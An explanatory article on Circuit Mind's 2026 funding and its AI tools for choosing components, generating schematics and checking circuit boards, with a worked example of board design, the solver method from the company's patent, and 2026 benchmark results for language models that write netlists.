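# Circuit Mind's $25 million funding and the use of AI to design and check circuit boards

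## What Circuit Mind announced, and how a circuit board is designed

Circuit Mind is a London company that makes software for designing circuit boards, which hold the components of an electronic product and connect them with copper tracks. On 28 October 2026 the company announced $25 million in funding and launched AVE (Agentic Verification Engine), a tool that looks for mistakes in a circuit before the board goes into production. The company's older product, ACE, chooses the components and draws the circuit from an engineer's outline of a device.

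AVE relies on AI agents, which are language models that use tools and check their results as they work through a task of several steps. A language model is an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text to read documents and write text or code. Circuit Mind wants to automate a job that involves a lot of reading. The company says engineers choose hundreds of components for a board, work through technical documents that can run to thousands of pages, and usually discover their mistakes only when they test the finished boards (Dina, 2026, *Circuit Mind raises $25m to design and check circuit boards with AI*).

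### The funding

The $25 million came from two rounds of investment. The investment firm Norwest led the $18.5 million Series A, which is typically the first large round a startup raises once it has a product to sell. The remaining amount, about $6.5 million, came from an earlier seed round, the smaller kind that precedes a Series A. The venture capital firm Third Prime led that round, which Circuit Mind did not disclose until October. The new money was therefore closer to $18.5 million than to $25 million, and the company may already have spent some of the seed money.

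Three existing shareholders, Third Prime, Differential Ventures and Blackhorn Ventures, invested again in the Series A. Lightscape VC was a new investor, and Dave Zilberman, a general partner at Norwest, joined the board. Circuit Mind plans to extend its software to more stages of electronics design, hire in sales, engineering and customer support, and open a US headquarters, according to Bipsiq's *Circuit Mind Raises $25 Million in Funding, Bringing Total to $33.4 Million* (2026).

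Subtracting the two rounds from the $33.4 million total leaves about $8.4 million in earlier funding, but public records of that money differ. Entrepreneur First's *Circuit Mind*, a profile by the startup investor where the two founders set up the company, lists a seed round of $1.95 million and a seed extension of $7 million, which add up to $8.95 million, roughly half a million more than the remainder. Oficina Nacional de Emprendimiento's *Circuit Mind*, an entry in a Spanish government directory of startups, lists seed rounds of £350,000 and $6.3 million. Seedtable's *Circuit Mind*, a commercial database entry, lists a single round of $6.6 million.

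The $7 million is probably a rounded figure for the round that the two databases list at $6.3 million and $6.6 million. Adding the $1.95 million brings the earlier money to between $8.25 million and $8.55 million, which fits the total the company says it has raised. The round most likely dates from the summer of 2022, since Parsers VC, another database, lists an investment by Differential in July of that year. It also lists Episode 1, 7percent Ventures and Join Capital among the backers. The 2022 round was about as large as the seed round that Third Prime led, but they cannot be the same round, because the total would then be about $27 million, more than $6 million short of the company's figure.

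### The founders and the company's first years

Tomide Adesanmi, the chief executive, and Basilio Gentile, the chief technology officer, started Circuit Mind in 2018. Adesanmi, an electronic systems engineer, had spent four years at the British defence company BAE Systems, where he worked on augmented-reality displays for pilots. Gentile had just finished a doctorate at ETH Zurich on algorithms for complex systems, and Entrepreneur First credits him with the algorithms behind the product.

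In *From architecture to schematic in 60 seconds*, an undated essay promoting ACE, Adesanmi recalled that routine tasks took up 80% of his time at BAE. He read component documents, kept dozens of manufacturers' web pages open, worked out which pin of one chip should connect to which pin of another, and checked whether distributors had the parts in stock. The percentage is one engineer's recollection in a sales document. The list of tasks is more useful because it shows that he thought he spent much more time finding and combining information than inventing circuits.

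He took his idea for a remedy from chip design. In the 1980s chip designers also worked from datasheets and drew their circuits by hand. The company Synopsys then developed software for logic synthesis, which turns a written description of what a chip should do into a network of logic gates that does it. Adesanmi credits this software with greatly increasing designers' productivity, and he wanted an equivalent for boards. At the October announcement he said that "electronics design hasn't changed in 40 years".

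Boards are harder to automate than the comparison suggests. A chip is built from a small number of standard building blocks, such as logic gates, and its manufacturer supplies an exact model of each. A board combines products from dozens of manufacturers, and the rules for using them are mostly in prose, tables and sample drawings meant for human readers. Software has to extract these rules before it can calculate anything. ECAD vendors, the companies that make electronic design software, did try to automate some of the work during those 40 years. They sold autorouters, programs that draw the copper tracks automatically, though Adesanmi says many engineers regard these as a complete failure.

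In 2021 the company joined Deeptech Labs, a startup accelerator in Cambridge. Clarke, in *AI-for-EDA startup raises funds from Cambridge ‘accelerator’*, wrote that the accelerator usually makes a small investment in return for 5 to 20 percent of the shares and provides a three-month development programme and access to mentors. At the time, Circuit Mind was also selling board design as a service, with its own staff using ACE, and trying to extend ACE to the physical arrangement of the board.

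An early description of the product, Deeptech Labs' *Circuit Mind*, says the software "fully automates" board design, works "without errors" and prepares a final design "ready for manufacture". According to Adesanmi's own essay, ACE produces only an initial circuit diagram and a list of parts, which the engineer then edits and completes. Circuit Mind launched ACE publicly about six years after the founders began, on 29 February 2024 according to the date in West (2024), *Architecture to circuit schematics in 60 seconds*. By October 2026 the company named Emerson and Schneider Electric among its users, and it still planned to use the new money to extend the software to further stages of design.

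### How engineers design a board

Engineers call the finished object a printed circuit board, or PCB. Almost every electronic product contains one, and a typical board carries hundreds if not thousands of components, according to SiliconANGLE's *Celus grabs $25M in Series A funding to automate electronic circuit board* (2022). A much smaller device, a battery-powered logger that records the temperature of a box of vaccines in transit, is enough to show the stages of designing a board.

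Design begins with requirements, a written list of what the product must do. Suppose the logger must record the temperature every ten minutes for a year, to within half a degree, on one coin-shaped battery. These requirements set limits for the circuit. Six readings an hour for 8,760 hours is 52,560 readings, which at two bytes each fill about 105 kilobytes of memory. A common coin cell holds about 220 milliamp-hours, enough to supply one milliamp for 220 hours. To last a year, it can supply an average of only 220 ÷ 8,760 = 0.025 milliamps, or 25 microamps, and somewhat less in the cold.

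The engineer uses the requirements to draw a **block diagram**, which shows the product's functions and which of them connect. The logger has five blocks: a battery, a processor, a temperature sensor, a memory, and a connector for reading the results on a computer. Lines connect the battery to every block that needs power, and the processor to the sensor, memory and connector. ACE takes this diagram, which has no part numbers yet, as its input.

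Then the engineer chooses parts. Distributors sell many temperature sensors, which differ in accuracy, price, size, current and the way they communicate. Each has a **datasheet**, in which the manufacturer describes the component's pins (the metal contacts that connect it to the board), its limits and recommended circuits. The logger's memory is easy to choose, since a 64-kilobyte chip is too small and a 128-kilobyte chip is enough. Other choices affect one another. A sensor that needs 5 volts cannot run from a 3-volt coin cell unless the engineer adds another chip to raise the voltage, and that chip also draws current, which counts towards the 25-microamp allowance. The result is the **parts list**, or bill of materials, which gives the quantity, exact part number and usually the price of every component on the board.

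The **schematic** is the diagram that names every component and shows how the pins connect. It holds far more than the block diagram. The single line between processor and sensor becomes two wires, one for the data and one for a clock signal that sets the pace, and each wire needs a resistor to hold it at the supply voltage while no chip is using it. The chips also need small capacitors next to their supply pins to keep the voltage steady. One electrical connection that joins two or more pins is a **net**, and the full list of nets is the **netlist**. Part of the logger's netlist might look like this:

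- Supply: the battery's positive terminal, the supply pins of the three chips, and one end of each resistor
- Ground: the battery's negative terminal and the ground pins of the three chips
- Data: one processor pin, pin 6 of the sensor, pin 5 of the memory, and the free end of the first resistor
- Clock: another processor pin, pin 1 of the sensor, pin 6 of the memory, and the free end of the second resistor

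Engineers draw schematics in an **ECAD (electronic computer-aided design) tool**, such as Altium Designer, OrCAD or KiCad, and the tool derives the netlist from the drawing. A program that examines the circuit can therefore work from this exact list instead of interpreting the drawing.

Before the design goes further, people and software check it for mistakes. The ECAD tool runs an **electrical rule check** (ERC), an automatic test for generic faults such as an unconnected pin or two outputs joined together. The ERC doesn't use the datasheets, so it won't notice if the engineer swaps the sensor's data and clock pins. Every pin is still connected and no two outputs clash, so the design passes the check, but the logger never records a temperature. To catch a fault like that, a colleague normally compares the schematic with the datasheets in a design review. Where exact voltages matter, engineers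 can also use **circuit simulation**, usually with a program called SPICE, which calculates the circuit's voltages and currents over time from models of the components. AVE is used at this stage to do part of the design review, comparing the schematic with datasheets and with a company's own design rules.

The next step is **layout**, in which the engineer places each component on the board and routes the copper tracks that connect the components in each net. Two tracks cannot cross on the same layer of copper without touching, so all but the simplest boards have several layers. A correct schematic can still lead to a poor board. The logger's schematic, for example, doesn't show that the sensor should sit well away from the battery, whose bulk would slow the sensor's response when the box warms up.

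A factory then makes the bare boards, a machine sets the components in place, and an oven melts the solder that attaches them. Engineers switch on the first few boards, measure voltages and currents, load the processor's program and compare the board's temperature readings with those of a good thermometer. For many products, an outside laboratory also tests safety and radio interference before the company may sell them.

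The worldwide total of this work is uncertain. The Royal Academy of Engineering's profile of the chief executive, *Tomide Adesanmi*, repeats an unsourced estimate of over a billion hours a year, at a cost of nearly £40 billion. Half a million people working full time would put in somewhat less than a billion hours a year. The estimate works out to about £40 an hour, a plausible cost for an engineer's time, so the £40 billion may simply be the hours multiplied by a wage. If so, it is not independent evidence of the size of the market.

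### Why late mistakes are expensive

An error is much easier to fix if someone finds it early. Suppose the logger's designer overlooks a line in a datasheet and picks a sensor that draws 100 microamps constantly because it has no sleep mode. The battery will then last at most 2,200 hours, about three months instead of a year. If a colleague notices at the design review, the designer can pick another sensor and redraw a few connections in an afternoon.

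If nobody notices the problem until the boards come back from the factory, the same correction requires a **respin**, a new manufacturing run of the board. Engineers can sometimes repair a prototype well enough to continue testing by cutting a track and soldering a wire across the board, but a company cannot sell thousands of loggers repaired this way. Rewiring also cannot fix a sensor that uses too much current. For a respin, the team has to trace the fault, correct the schematic and layout, order boards and parts, wait for the factory, and repeat the tests, sometimes including those at the outside laboratory.

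Even when everything goes well, this takes weeks. Dumont, Herbert and colleagues (2026) wrote in *DRCY* that respins can delay products by months. They work for AllSpice, which sells automated design review, so they have an interest in making the problem seem large. But a delay of months is believable given the steps involved, especially when a part is out of stock or the laboratory has a queue.

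Most of the money spent on a respin pays for people's time. Bare boards for something as small as the logger cost very little, and a hobbyist who gets one wrong may lose $20 and two weeks. But if three professional engineers each cost their employer $12,000 a month and a respin occupies them for six weeks, their time alone costs $54,000. These are round numbers chosen for illustration, but a respin can easily cost tens of thousands of dollars, before the company counts the parts on a large board or the sales it loses by being late.

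Adesanmi wrote that at BAE he constantly worried that he had missed a crucial detail in a datasheet that would force an unplanned respin. AVE, which compares schematics with datasheets, addresses that kind of error. It can do little about respins caused by a badly placed component, a factory fault or a customer who changes the requirements halfway through.

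## Choosing parts and generating a schematic with ACE

ACE (Assistant to Circuit Engineers) turns a block diagram into a schematic and parts list. Adesanmi demonstrated the steps live in Altium's podcast interview *AI in Electronics Design with Circuit Mind's Tomide Adesanmi* (2024). Altium makes ECAD software and also runs Nexar, which supplies Circuit Mind with stock and price data, so both companies had an interest in showing the product at its best.

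### The engineer's steps

To draw the diagram, the engineer searches a menu for a function such as "temperature sensor", drags its block onto the page and draws lines to the blocks it must connect to. If the engineer doesn't name a communication method for a line, ACE picks one that both chips support. The vaccine logger's data and clock wires, for example, use a common method called I2C. Another method, SPI, is usually faster but needs more wires.

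The engineer then sets requirements on each block and decides how much to leave to the software. An accelerometer, a chip that senses motion, has dozens of settings in ACE, and the engineer can leave blank any that don't matter. A microcontroller is a small processor with its own memory on the same chip. According to EEJournal's *From Architecture to PCB Schematic in 60 Seconds!*, a preview of the 2024 launch, the engineer can accept any microcontroller, ask for a data width of 8, 16 or 32 bits, name a manufacturer or family, or insist on an exact part and package. For the logger, the engineer might ask for at least 128 kilobytes of memory and accuracy to within half a degree, but fix the microcontroller's part number because the company has already written software for that chip.

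When Adesanmi entered a combination of requirements that no component met, ACE warned him, and he had to choose another manufacturer before it would run.

The engineer uses sliders to set how much cost, size, power and availability count. A separate filter limits the search to parts in stock at distributors the engineer picks from a list of more than 300. The engineer clicks a button to start a design, and can change the sliders and start another version while ACE works on the first. Adesanmi told Altium to expect a design to take one to ten minutes, and one he started during the interview took about four. The "60 seconds" in Circuit Mind's advertising is the low end of that range.

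He also compared finished designs. The version optimised for cost had $13 of parts, while the version optimised for power cost about twice as much but used 95% less power, only 14 milliwatts. On those figures the cheaper version used about 280 milliwatts, so the extra $13 saved about 266 milliwatts, at about 5 cents each. That is poor value for a device that plugs into the wall, but the saving could make the difference between a usable and an unusable battery-powered product. ACE can calculate the cost and power of each design, but only someone who knows the product can judge whether the power saving justifies the extra cost.

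A design that Adesanmi ran without the stock filter included unavailable parts. With the filter on and a quantity of 100, ACE found enough of every part, in one case by splitting the order for a voltage regulator among three distributors.

Each result comes with notes on the software's assumptions. ACE exports the schematic, its symbols and sometimes the footprints (the patterns of copper pads that hold the components) to Altium Designer, OrCAD and other tools. The engineer does the layout in one of those tools, since ACE doesn't do layout.

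### The component library and supply data

ACE gets its information about components from a library of models, which Circuit Mind called COMMODORE in 2024. EEJournal described each model as a "digital twin" containing anything an engineer can read in the datasheet. The model of the logger's temperature sensor would have to include its supply voltage range, accuracy, current draw, and I2C interface, with data on pin 6 and clock on pin 1.

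Prices and stock change too often for a fixed library, so ACE gets them from Nexar. Nexar also supplies each part's lifecycle status, which shows whether the manufacturer still recommends the part for new designs or has stopped making it. This matters because even a circuit that uses very little power is of little use if its main chip soon goes out of production.

ACE also adds the small parts that block diagrams leave out. These include resistors and capacitors like the logger's, as well as crystals, which keep time for a processor. ACE also adds level translators, chips that convert signals between voltages so that, for example, a 1.8-volt sensor can communicate with a 3.3-volt processor.

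Electromaker's *Circuit Mind Turns Block Diagrams into Schematics Fast* reports that the company added automatic power-system design in 2025. The software chooses the regulators, which turn the battery or mains supply into the voltages that the other chips need. Regulators are awkward to choose by hand because each must supply the combined current of the chips connected to it. If the engineer changes one sensor late in the design, the regulator may no longer be suitable.

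### Why choosing parts is a search problem

Suppose a board has twelve blocks and the library holds 50 candidate parts for each. There are 50^12, or about 2.4 × 10^20, ways to pick one part per block. A computer that checked a billion combinations per second would need about 7,700 years to check them all. Engineers working by hand consider far fewer candidates. Adesanmi recalled looking at about five datasheets per block in his old job, though even five candidates per block give 244 million combinations.

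The problem is hard because parts affect one another. If the choice in one block had no effect on the others, software could find the cheapest part for each block separately and would look at only 12 × 50 = 600 parts. The following example uses two blocks to illustrate the difficulty and does not describe Circuit Mind's algorithm.

A board needs a microcontroller and a sensor. Microcontroller A costs $2.00 and runs at 3.3 volts, and B costs $2.20 and runs at 1.8 volts. Sensor X costs $1.00 and runs at 1.8 volts, and Y costs $1.35 and runs at 3.3 volts. If the voltages differ, the board also needs a $0.40 level translator.

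| Design | Two main parts | Translator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + X | $3.00 | $0.40 | $3.40 |
| A + Y | $3.35 | none | $3.35 |
| B + X | $3.20 | none | $3.20 |
| B + Y | $3.55 | $0.40 | $3.95 |

An engineer who takes the cheapest part for each block chooses A and X and pays $3.40. The cheapest whole design uses B and X and costs $3.20, even though B is the more expensive microcontroller.

To find this automatically, the engineer can hand the problem to a solver, a general-purpose program that finds the best values for a set of variables. Let a, b, x and y each equal 1 if the design includes that part and 0 if it doesn't, and let t equal 1 if it includes the translator. The solver must minimise the total price

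2.00a + 2.20b + 1.00x + 1.35y + 0.40t

while obeying four constraints:

- a + b = 1 (exactly one microcontroller)
- x + y = 1 (exactly one sensor)
- t ≥ a + x − 1 (A with X needs a translator)
- t ≥ b + y − 1 (B with Y needs a translator)

If a and x are both 1, the third constraint makes t at least 1. For A with Y or B with X, t can be 0, and the solver leaves the translator out because it costs 40 cents.

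Solvers use a method called branch and bound to avoid pricing every design. Suppose the solver has already found that B and X together cost $3.20. Sensor Y costs $1.35 and no microcontroller costs less than $2.00, so every design with Y costs at least $3.35. The solver can discard both designs with Y without calculating either total. In the twelve-block problem, discarding one part this way removes 50^11 combinations, almost five billion billion. Adesanmi said that ACE "looks at" trillions of combinations, but that is probably the number of possible designs, not the number the software examines one by one.

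Real boards have several goals at once. With C for the total price of the parts, S for their area, P for the power they use and R for a penalty on parts that are hard to buy, the solver would minimise

w₁C + w₂S + w₃P + w₄R

where the four weights come from the sliders. The constraints would now include these:

- each block gets exactly one part
- connected parts share a communication method and a voltage, or have a translator between them
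- the current each regulator can supply ≥ the sum of the currents its chips draw
- C, S and P each stay below any limit the engineer has set

The solver can trade a requirement off against price if the engineer enters it as a weight rather than a constraint. For example, the logger has a limit of 25 microamps. If the engineer only moves the power slider halfway up, the solver may select a design that draws 30 microamps because it is a dollar cheaper. Entering the limit as a constraint rules that design out, whatever its price.

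### What the patent discloses

*Computer-implemented circuit schematic design* (Gentile, Kirberich and colleagues, 2024), Circuit Mind's patent, describes a larger version of the same approach. The software turns each block into a "filter", a list of candidate parts from which the solver will choose one. It turns each line in the block diagram into one or more "arcs", which are possible connections between the parts in two lists. Each part and arc gets a variable that marks whether the design includes it. The software generates the constraints from stored templates, so nobody has to rewrite them for each board. It then passes the problem to an existing solver, such as the commercial Gurobi or the open-source CBC, and draws a schematic from the answer. If no design satisfies the constraints, it reports that no solution exists.

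The inventors' example has two candidate microcontrollers, three accelerometers and one magnetometer (a sensor of magnetic fields), which makes six combinations. The magnetometer communicates only through a UART, another kind of serial link, and only the second microcontroller has one. The constraints therefore rule out the first microcontroller, and with it half the combinations, before the solver considers price.

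The patent's objective is a weighted sum of price, size and power. The price term allows for quantity discounts, so using the same regulator twice can cost less than using two different ones. The printed formula has a minus sign in front of the power term, presumably by mistake, because a solver minimising the total would then favour parts that use more power. The formula also gives each part a single power figure, which is only a rough approximation for a device like the logger. The logger's processor sleeps nearly all the time and may then draw a thousandth of its working current, so its average draw depends on software that hasn't been written yet.

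In the patent, an engineer can define a module in advance, such as a microcontroller joined to a power converter, and the solver can use the whole module to fill a block. The solver still chooses the individual parts within the module, so it isn't copying a finished circuit, but some of the design knowledge comes from the engineer. This qualifies the company's claims of originality, including the claim, reported by Electromaker, that ACE works without reference designs (the sample circuits that manufacturers publish for engineers to copy).

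The inventors mention the small supporting parts only when describing how engineers work by hand, and don't explain how software should add them. Perhaps each component model includes a rule from its datasheet, such as one capacitor for each supply pin. The patent application dates from January 2022, two years before the public launch, and ACE may have changed a good deal since then.

The legal protection is narrower than the company first sought. The first claim of the application, also titled *Computer-implemented circuit schematic design* (2023), covered any method that turned circuit requirements into variables and constraints and used a solver to produce a schematic. The claim granted in July 2024 also requires a library of candidate parts, a variable for each candidate and an objective to optimise. On a plain reading, it would not cover a rival program that found a workable circuit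 without trying to optimise it.

Patent Leaderboard's database *Issued Patents All Time* lists no other US patent under Adesanmi's name. Earlier researchers had also worked from block diagrams. *Polymorphic Blocks* (Lin et al., 2020), which the patent cites, describes a system that models currents and voltages and lets engineers use abstract blocks, such as a generic resistor, and choose the specific component later. Anyone can buy or download the solvers the patent names, but a competitor would probably find it harder to copy the library, which takes a great deal of reading and checking to build.

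### From "deterministic AI" to AI agents

Circuit Mind has changed how it describes its technology. In an early, undated interview with New Electronics (*Designing reliable electronics in just seconds*), Adesanmi said the company wanted to build "an extremely complex artificial intelligence" that would design complete boards. By the launch in February 2024, the company was using the term "deterministic AI". Deterministic software follows fixed steps, so the same input always gives the same output.

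At that time the company distinguished its software from language models. In answers to common questions printed by EEJournal, it promised "No statistical guesses and no hallucinations". Adesanmi told Altium that professional engineers couldn't use a tool that was sometimes wrong in the way ChatGPT was, and that his team had spent four and a half years on algorithms that "solve for a circuit". The company used language models only to help build the component library, with people supervising the work.

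The word "deterministic" later became less prominent. *From Block Diagram to Schematic in Minutes* (Peterson, 2025) and *Circuit Mind Study Finds AI Automation Driving Measurable Gains in Circuit Design* (Cox, 2026) both used the vague term "AI-powered automation". In October 2026, Dina described the platform as combining AI agents, a "patented, physics-based decision engine" and each customer's engineering rules.

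The decision engine was most likely developed from the solver, since that is what the company patented. The term "physics-based" somewhat overstates what the patent describes. The solver's constraints cover physical quantities such as voltages, currents and frequencies, but checking that a regulator can supply enough current is mostly addition. The patent doesn't describe a simulation of how the circuit behaves over time, although the company may have added one since. The agents' role is less clear in ACE than in AVE.

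Siemens also combines the two kinds of software. Hertz (2026) reported in *Siemens Upgrades Its AI Agent to Enable Self-Verifying Agentic AI EDA Workflows* that Siemens now sends its agent's decisions through deterministic, physics-based programs that check each step. A language model can interpret a vague request or a badly formatted datasheet, while conventional software is better at confirming that the currents add up. This division of work helps explain why Circuit Mind, which once advertised itself as different from ChatGPT, could adopt agents without giving up its earlier work.

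### What determinism guarantees

If ACE's search is deterministic, an engineer who runs the same block diagram twice with the same settings and data will get the same schematic. This makes the tool easier to test, because an engineer who changes only one requirement knows that any difference in the result comes from that change. In practice, though, stock and prices change, so an engineer who runs a design on Monday and again on Friday may get different parts because a distributor has sold out of one.

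A repeatable design can still be wrong. If the library listed the logger's sensor with its data and clock pins swapped, ACE would connect the sensor incorrectly in every design that includes it, and running the program again would repeat the mistake. If the engineer forgot to mention that the logger travels in a freezer van, the solver could choose a battery that meets every stated requirement but fails in the cold. No solver can guarantee the "error-free circuit design options" that Entrepreneur First advertises.

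Small error rates in the library would add up. Suppose, for illustration, that a design uses twelve chips whose models contain 200 facts each. The design then depends on as many as 2,400 facts, and at 99.9% accuracy about two of them are wrong. Many such errors would be harmless because the circuit doesn't use the affected feature, but a wrong pin number or voltage limit could ruin the board. Since language models helped to build the library, a hallucination could still reach the schematic if the person checking the chip's model missed it. Once someone finds an error, the company can correct the entry for all later designs.

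The constraints protect the engineer more than determinism does. A developer can often make a language model repeat its answers by fixing its random choices, but that doesn't make the answers more accurate. A working solver won't return a design that breaks a constraint it has been given, such as a voltage limit. If it runs to completion, it also proves that no design in the library scores better on the chosen weights. That can take too long for a large board, so users of such solvers often stop them early and accept a design close to the best.

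The solver can choose only parts in its library, and only for functions that someone has modelled. A language model accepts requests in ordinary English and can attempt a circuit that nobody prepared it for, but it has no built-in guarantee that the connections are right. In *CircuitLM*, Al Hasan, Raiyan and colleagues (2026) use several cooperating language-model agents to turn written requests into schematics, aiming to let people without expertise build prototypes. In *PCBSchemaGen*, Zou, Han and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches by having a language model design the circuit under explicit constraints on chip packages and pins. They chose a method that needs no additional training, partly because few board schematics are openly available to train on.

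## Having a language model write the schematic

A netlist is text, so a language model can write one much as it writes a computer program. In 2026 several research groups measured how often the resulting circuits are correct, and their headline figures range from 8% to 94%. None of the groups tested Circuit Mind's product, ACE, which takes a rival approach by choosing parts with a solver, so these figures don't measure its accuracy.

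### Whole boards from a written description

The lowest figure comes from *HWE-Bench* (Qiu, Xiao and Pan, 2026), a benchmark, or fixed set of tasks for comparing models, released in March. The researchers collected 300 real projects from GitHub and OSHWLab, two websites where people share designs, and 2,914 datasheets. The projects cover eight fields, including cars, medical devices and industrial equipment. Only 18 have 50 component pins or fewer, and 130 have more than 100.

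The researchers rewrote each project's description as a list of requirements and converted the datasheets from PDF into structured text. Each model then worked through four stages:

1. Divide the device into modules, such as power, processor and communication.
2. Choose components for each module from the datasheets.
3. Write a netlist for each module.
4. Join the modules into one netlist for the whole board.

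For the vaccine logger, a model would separate the battery supply from the sensing, pick a temperature sensor, connect the sensor's pins and resistors into a module, and then connect that module to the processor.

Static rules, which the researchers wrote in advance for each project, check that the finished netlist connects the right pins and that the chips at both ends of a link use the same communication method. A program then converts the netlist for LTspice, a version of SPICE, and runs it in a test that human experts prepared from a correct circuit. To pass, the design must not cause a damaging fault, such as a short circuit, and must keep the voltages and currents at the test points within set limits. The last column below counts only designs that pass every check and work as a whole without human correction.

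| Model | Static rules | Simulation | Wholly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.73% | 67.92% | 8.15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.17% | 57.92% | 6.58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.30% | 60.00% | 5.16% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 74.78% | 54.17% | 5.12% |
| Qwen3-Max | 69.59% | 60.21% | 5.03% |
| Grok-4 | 63.46% | 51.67% | 4.4% |

The models did best on pins with familiar names, such as SDA for data and CLK for clock, which are common in the published code they were trained on. They did worse on chips with several ground pins, some of which they left unconnected, and on pins that can do more than one job. A microcontroller pin may be able to read a voltage or send a signal, but not both at once, and models sometimes gave one pin two jobs. In a soldering-station project, a model used the same label for a driver transistor connection in one module and a microcontroller connection in another.

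The exact percentages deserve some caution. Qiu and colleagues write that most models score higher in simulation than on the static rules, but in their tables all six models score lower. They also don't give the number of designs used for the final column, and 8.15% of 300 would be 24.45 boards. Every simulation score for a single field is a multiple of one-sixtieth, although the fields contain between 23 and 68 projects. This suggests that the simulations covered a fixed set of 60 checks per field and not every design.

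The static rules may also be too strict, and some of the designs that failed may have been usable. Two engineers can draw different circuits that both work, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that no single rule can cover every valid design. Even so, a result below 10% is about what one would expect given the models' partial scores.

### How small errors add up

A board works only if all its important connections are right. If a model gets each connection right with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance that all n connections are right is pⁿ. A model with 99% accuracy per connection would get a board with 250 connections entirely right 8.1% of the time (0.99²⁵⁰). The part of the logger's netlist shown earlier has 18 pin connections, so the same model would get it right about 83% of the time.

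| Accuracy per connection | 18 connections | 100 connections | 250 connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 83% | 37% | 8.1% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 78% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% | 98% |

The models in HWE-Bench scored well below 99% on the static rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 77.73%, and at that rate a design that faced only ten independent checks would pass them all about 8% of the time. But errors tend to cluster, because a model that misunderstands one chip may connect several of its pins wrongly. Clustering leaves more boards free of errors than the formula predicts for the same average accuracy, so the formula gives only a rough estimate.

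The same pattern appears in tests of a much more successful system. *pcbGPT* (King, Kehrberg and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that searches the parts library of KiCad, the free ECAD tool, and summarises the datasheets of the parts it finds. The agent writes the circuit as Python code, and the system runs the code and an electrical rule check. A second agent then looks for faults that the rule check can't find, such as a missing resistor. The first agent receives a list of the problems and revises the circuit until the circuit passes or the agent runs out of attempts.

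The researchers, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the sensor maker Bosch Sensortec, wrote 20 tasks and a reference circuit for each. The tasks range from a filter with two components to a wireless motion logger with 34. A generated circuit passes only if it matches the reference exactly, apart from optional parts and interchangeable pins. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex ran each task five times. It passed in 90% of its runs and passed every task at least once. On the five hard tasks its pass rate was 72%, although its circuits' average similarity to the references rounded to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the task for a USB-connected sensor node, the average similarity was 0.99 but only one of the five runs passed.

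The reference circuits for the hard tasks have an average of 89 connected pins. If wrong connections were the only kind of error and occurred independently, a 72% pass rate would require about 99.63% accuracy per pin. A 99% pass rate would require about 99.989%, which means about 33 times fewer errors per pin.

Most of the remaining errors concern small details. A human grader judged 115 of the 400 circuits from all four models to be faulty. Of these, 59% had a missing, unnecessary or wrong type of supporting part, 40% had a wrong connection between modules, and 34% had a supporting part with the wrong value; many had more than one fault. Larger circuits failed more often, with a correlation of 0.86 between a task's component count and its failure rate. The grader accepted every circuit that the automatic comparison had accepted, plus ten that it had rejected, so exact matching slightly understates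 how many circuits work. King and colleagues conclude that the system produces useful first drafts that an expert still has to review.

### Supplying facts and allowing repairs

PCBSchemaGen, the system that combines a language model with explicit constraints, reached the highest figure. Zou and colleagues greatly expanded their tests in the June 2026 version, which covers 62 tasks they wrote themselves and 165 they adapted from published schematics. Each task names the circuit's inputs, outputs and required components, so the model has fewer parts to choose than it would in HWE-Bench.

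The system first prepares a short record for each chip. A program extracts the pin table from the datasheet, and a language model gives each pin one of 32 roles, such as "supply" or "logic input". The model then fills in four kinds of rule, one of which forbids joining a chip's supply pin to its ground pin. People check and correct the records. In an audit of 482 pins, the model's rules scored 0.86 before correction and 0.98 afterwards, on a scale where 1 means every rule is right and none is missing. Like ACE, the system depends on a library that people have to check.

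Next, the model receives the records for the relevant chips, a worked example and some general design advice. It writes a Python program that defines the circuit, and the program produces a netlist and a KiCad schematic. An automatic verifier, which contains no language model, tests the circuit in five layers, beginning with the most serious faults:

- Electrical faults, such as a chip with no path to a power supply
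- Power-circuit rules, such as keeping isolated parts of a circuit separate
- Pin roles, to find connections between pins that don't belong together
- Supporting parts, such as a filter capacitor that the datasheet requires
- The overall arrangement of well-known circuits, such as voltage converters

The verifier gives a circuit a score from 0 to 1 instead of a simple pass or fail. Each layer has a base score, and a circuit with fewer errors in a layer comes closer to the base score of the next one:

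score = b + (c − b) × (1 − e/m)

Here b is the base score of the layer the circuit fails, c is the base score of the next layer, e is the number of errors, and m is the number of errors at which the circuit gets no extra credit. In one example, the model swapped the two outputs of a gate driver, a chip that switches a pair of power transistors. The circuit failed the pin-role layer, which has a base score of 0.5. The next layer has a base score of 0.6 and m is 50, so with one error the score was 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 − 1/50) = 0.598.

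The verifier also reports which pins are wrong, and the model gets up to three chances to repair the circuit. Before each repair, the system chooses a draft using a method called Thompson sampling. It gives a draft with score r a probability distribution, Beta(1 + 5r, 1 + 5(1 − r)), which represents how promising the draft seems. It then draws a random number from each draft's distribution and repairs the draft with the highest number. The distribution for a draft that scored 0.8 starts with an average of 0.71, and the distribution for one that scored 0.1 starts with 0.21, so the system usually picks the better draft but sometimes tries the other. It updates the distributions with the results of each repair. This stops the system from spending every attempt on a draft that looks good but has a basic flaw.

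Each model attempted every task 15 separate times. GPT-5.4 passed 94.0% of its attempts on the 62 tasks and 79.3% on the 165 tasks. Gemma-4-31B, a much smaller Google model that anyone can download, passed 81.3% and 69.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on the 62 tasks, at 94.3%, but the researchers left it out of the larger test because of the cost.

The 165 tasks are the better guide to how the system would handle new work. Zou and colleagues fixed the verifier, the prompts and the repair method on 15 April 2026, before they wrote these tasks, so they couldn't adjust the system to suit the tasks. The tasks use 439 different chips, compared with 41 in the smaller set, and the system had to prepare records for new chips as they came up. GPT-5.4's score was about 15 percentage points lower on the 165 tasks.

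The researchers also removed parts of the system to measure how much each contributed. The table gives Gemma's results on the 62 tasks, including the 17 hard ones.

| Version of the system | All tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 81.3% | 47.1% |
| No chip records | 26.8% | 2.0% |
| Four fresh attempts instead of repairs | 60.5% | 6.7% |
| Repairs, but told only pass or fail | 57.7% | 11.8% |
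| Repairs, but told only the type of error | 60.4% | 13.3% |

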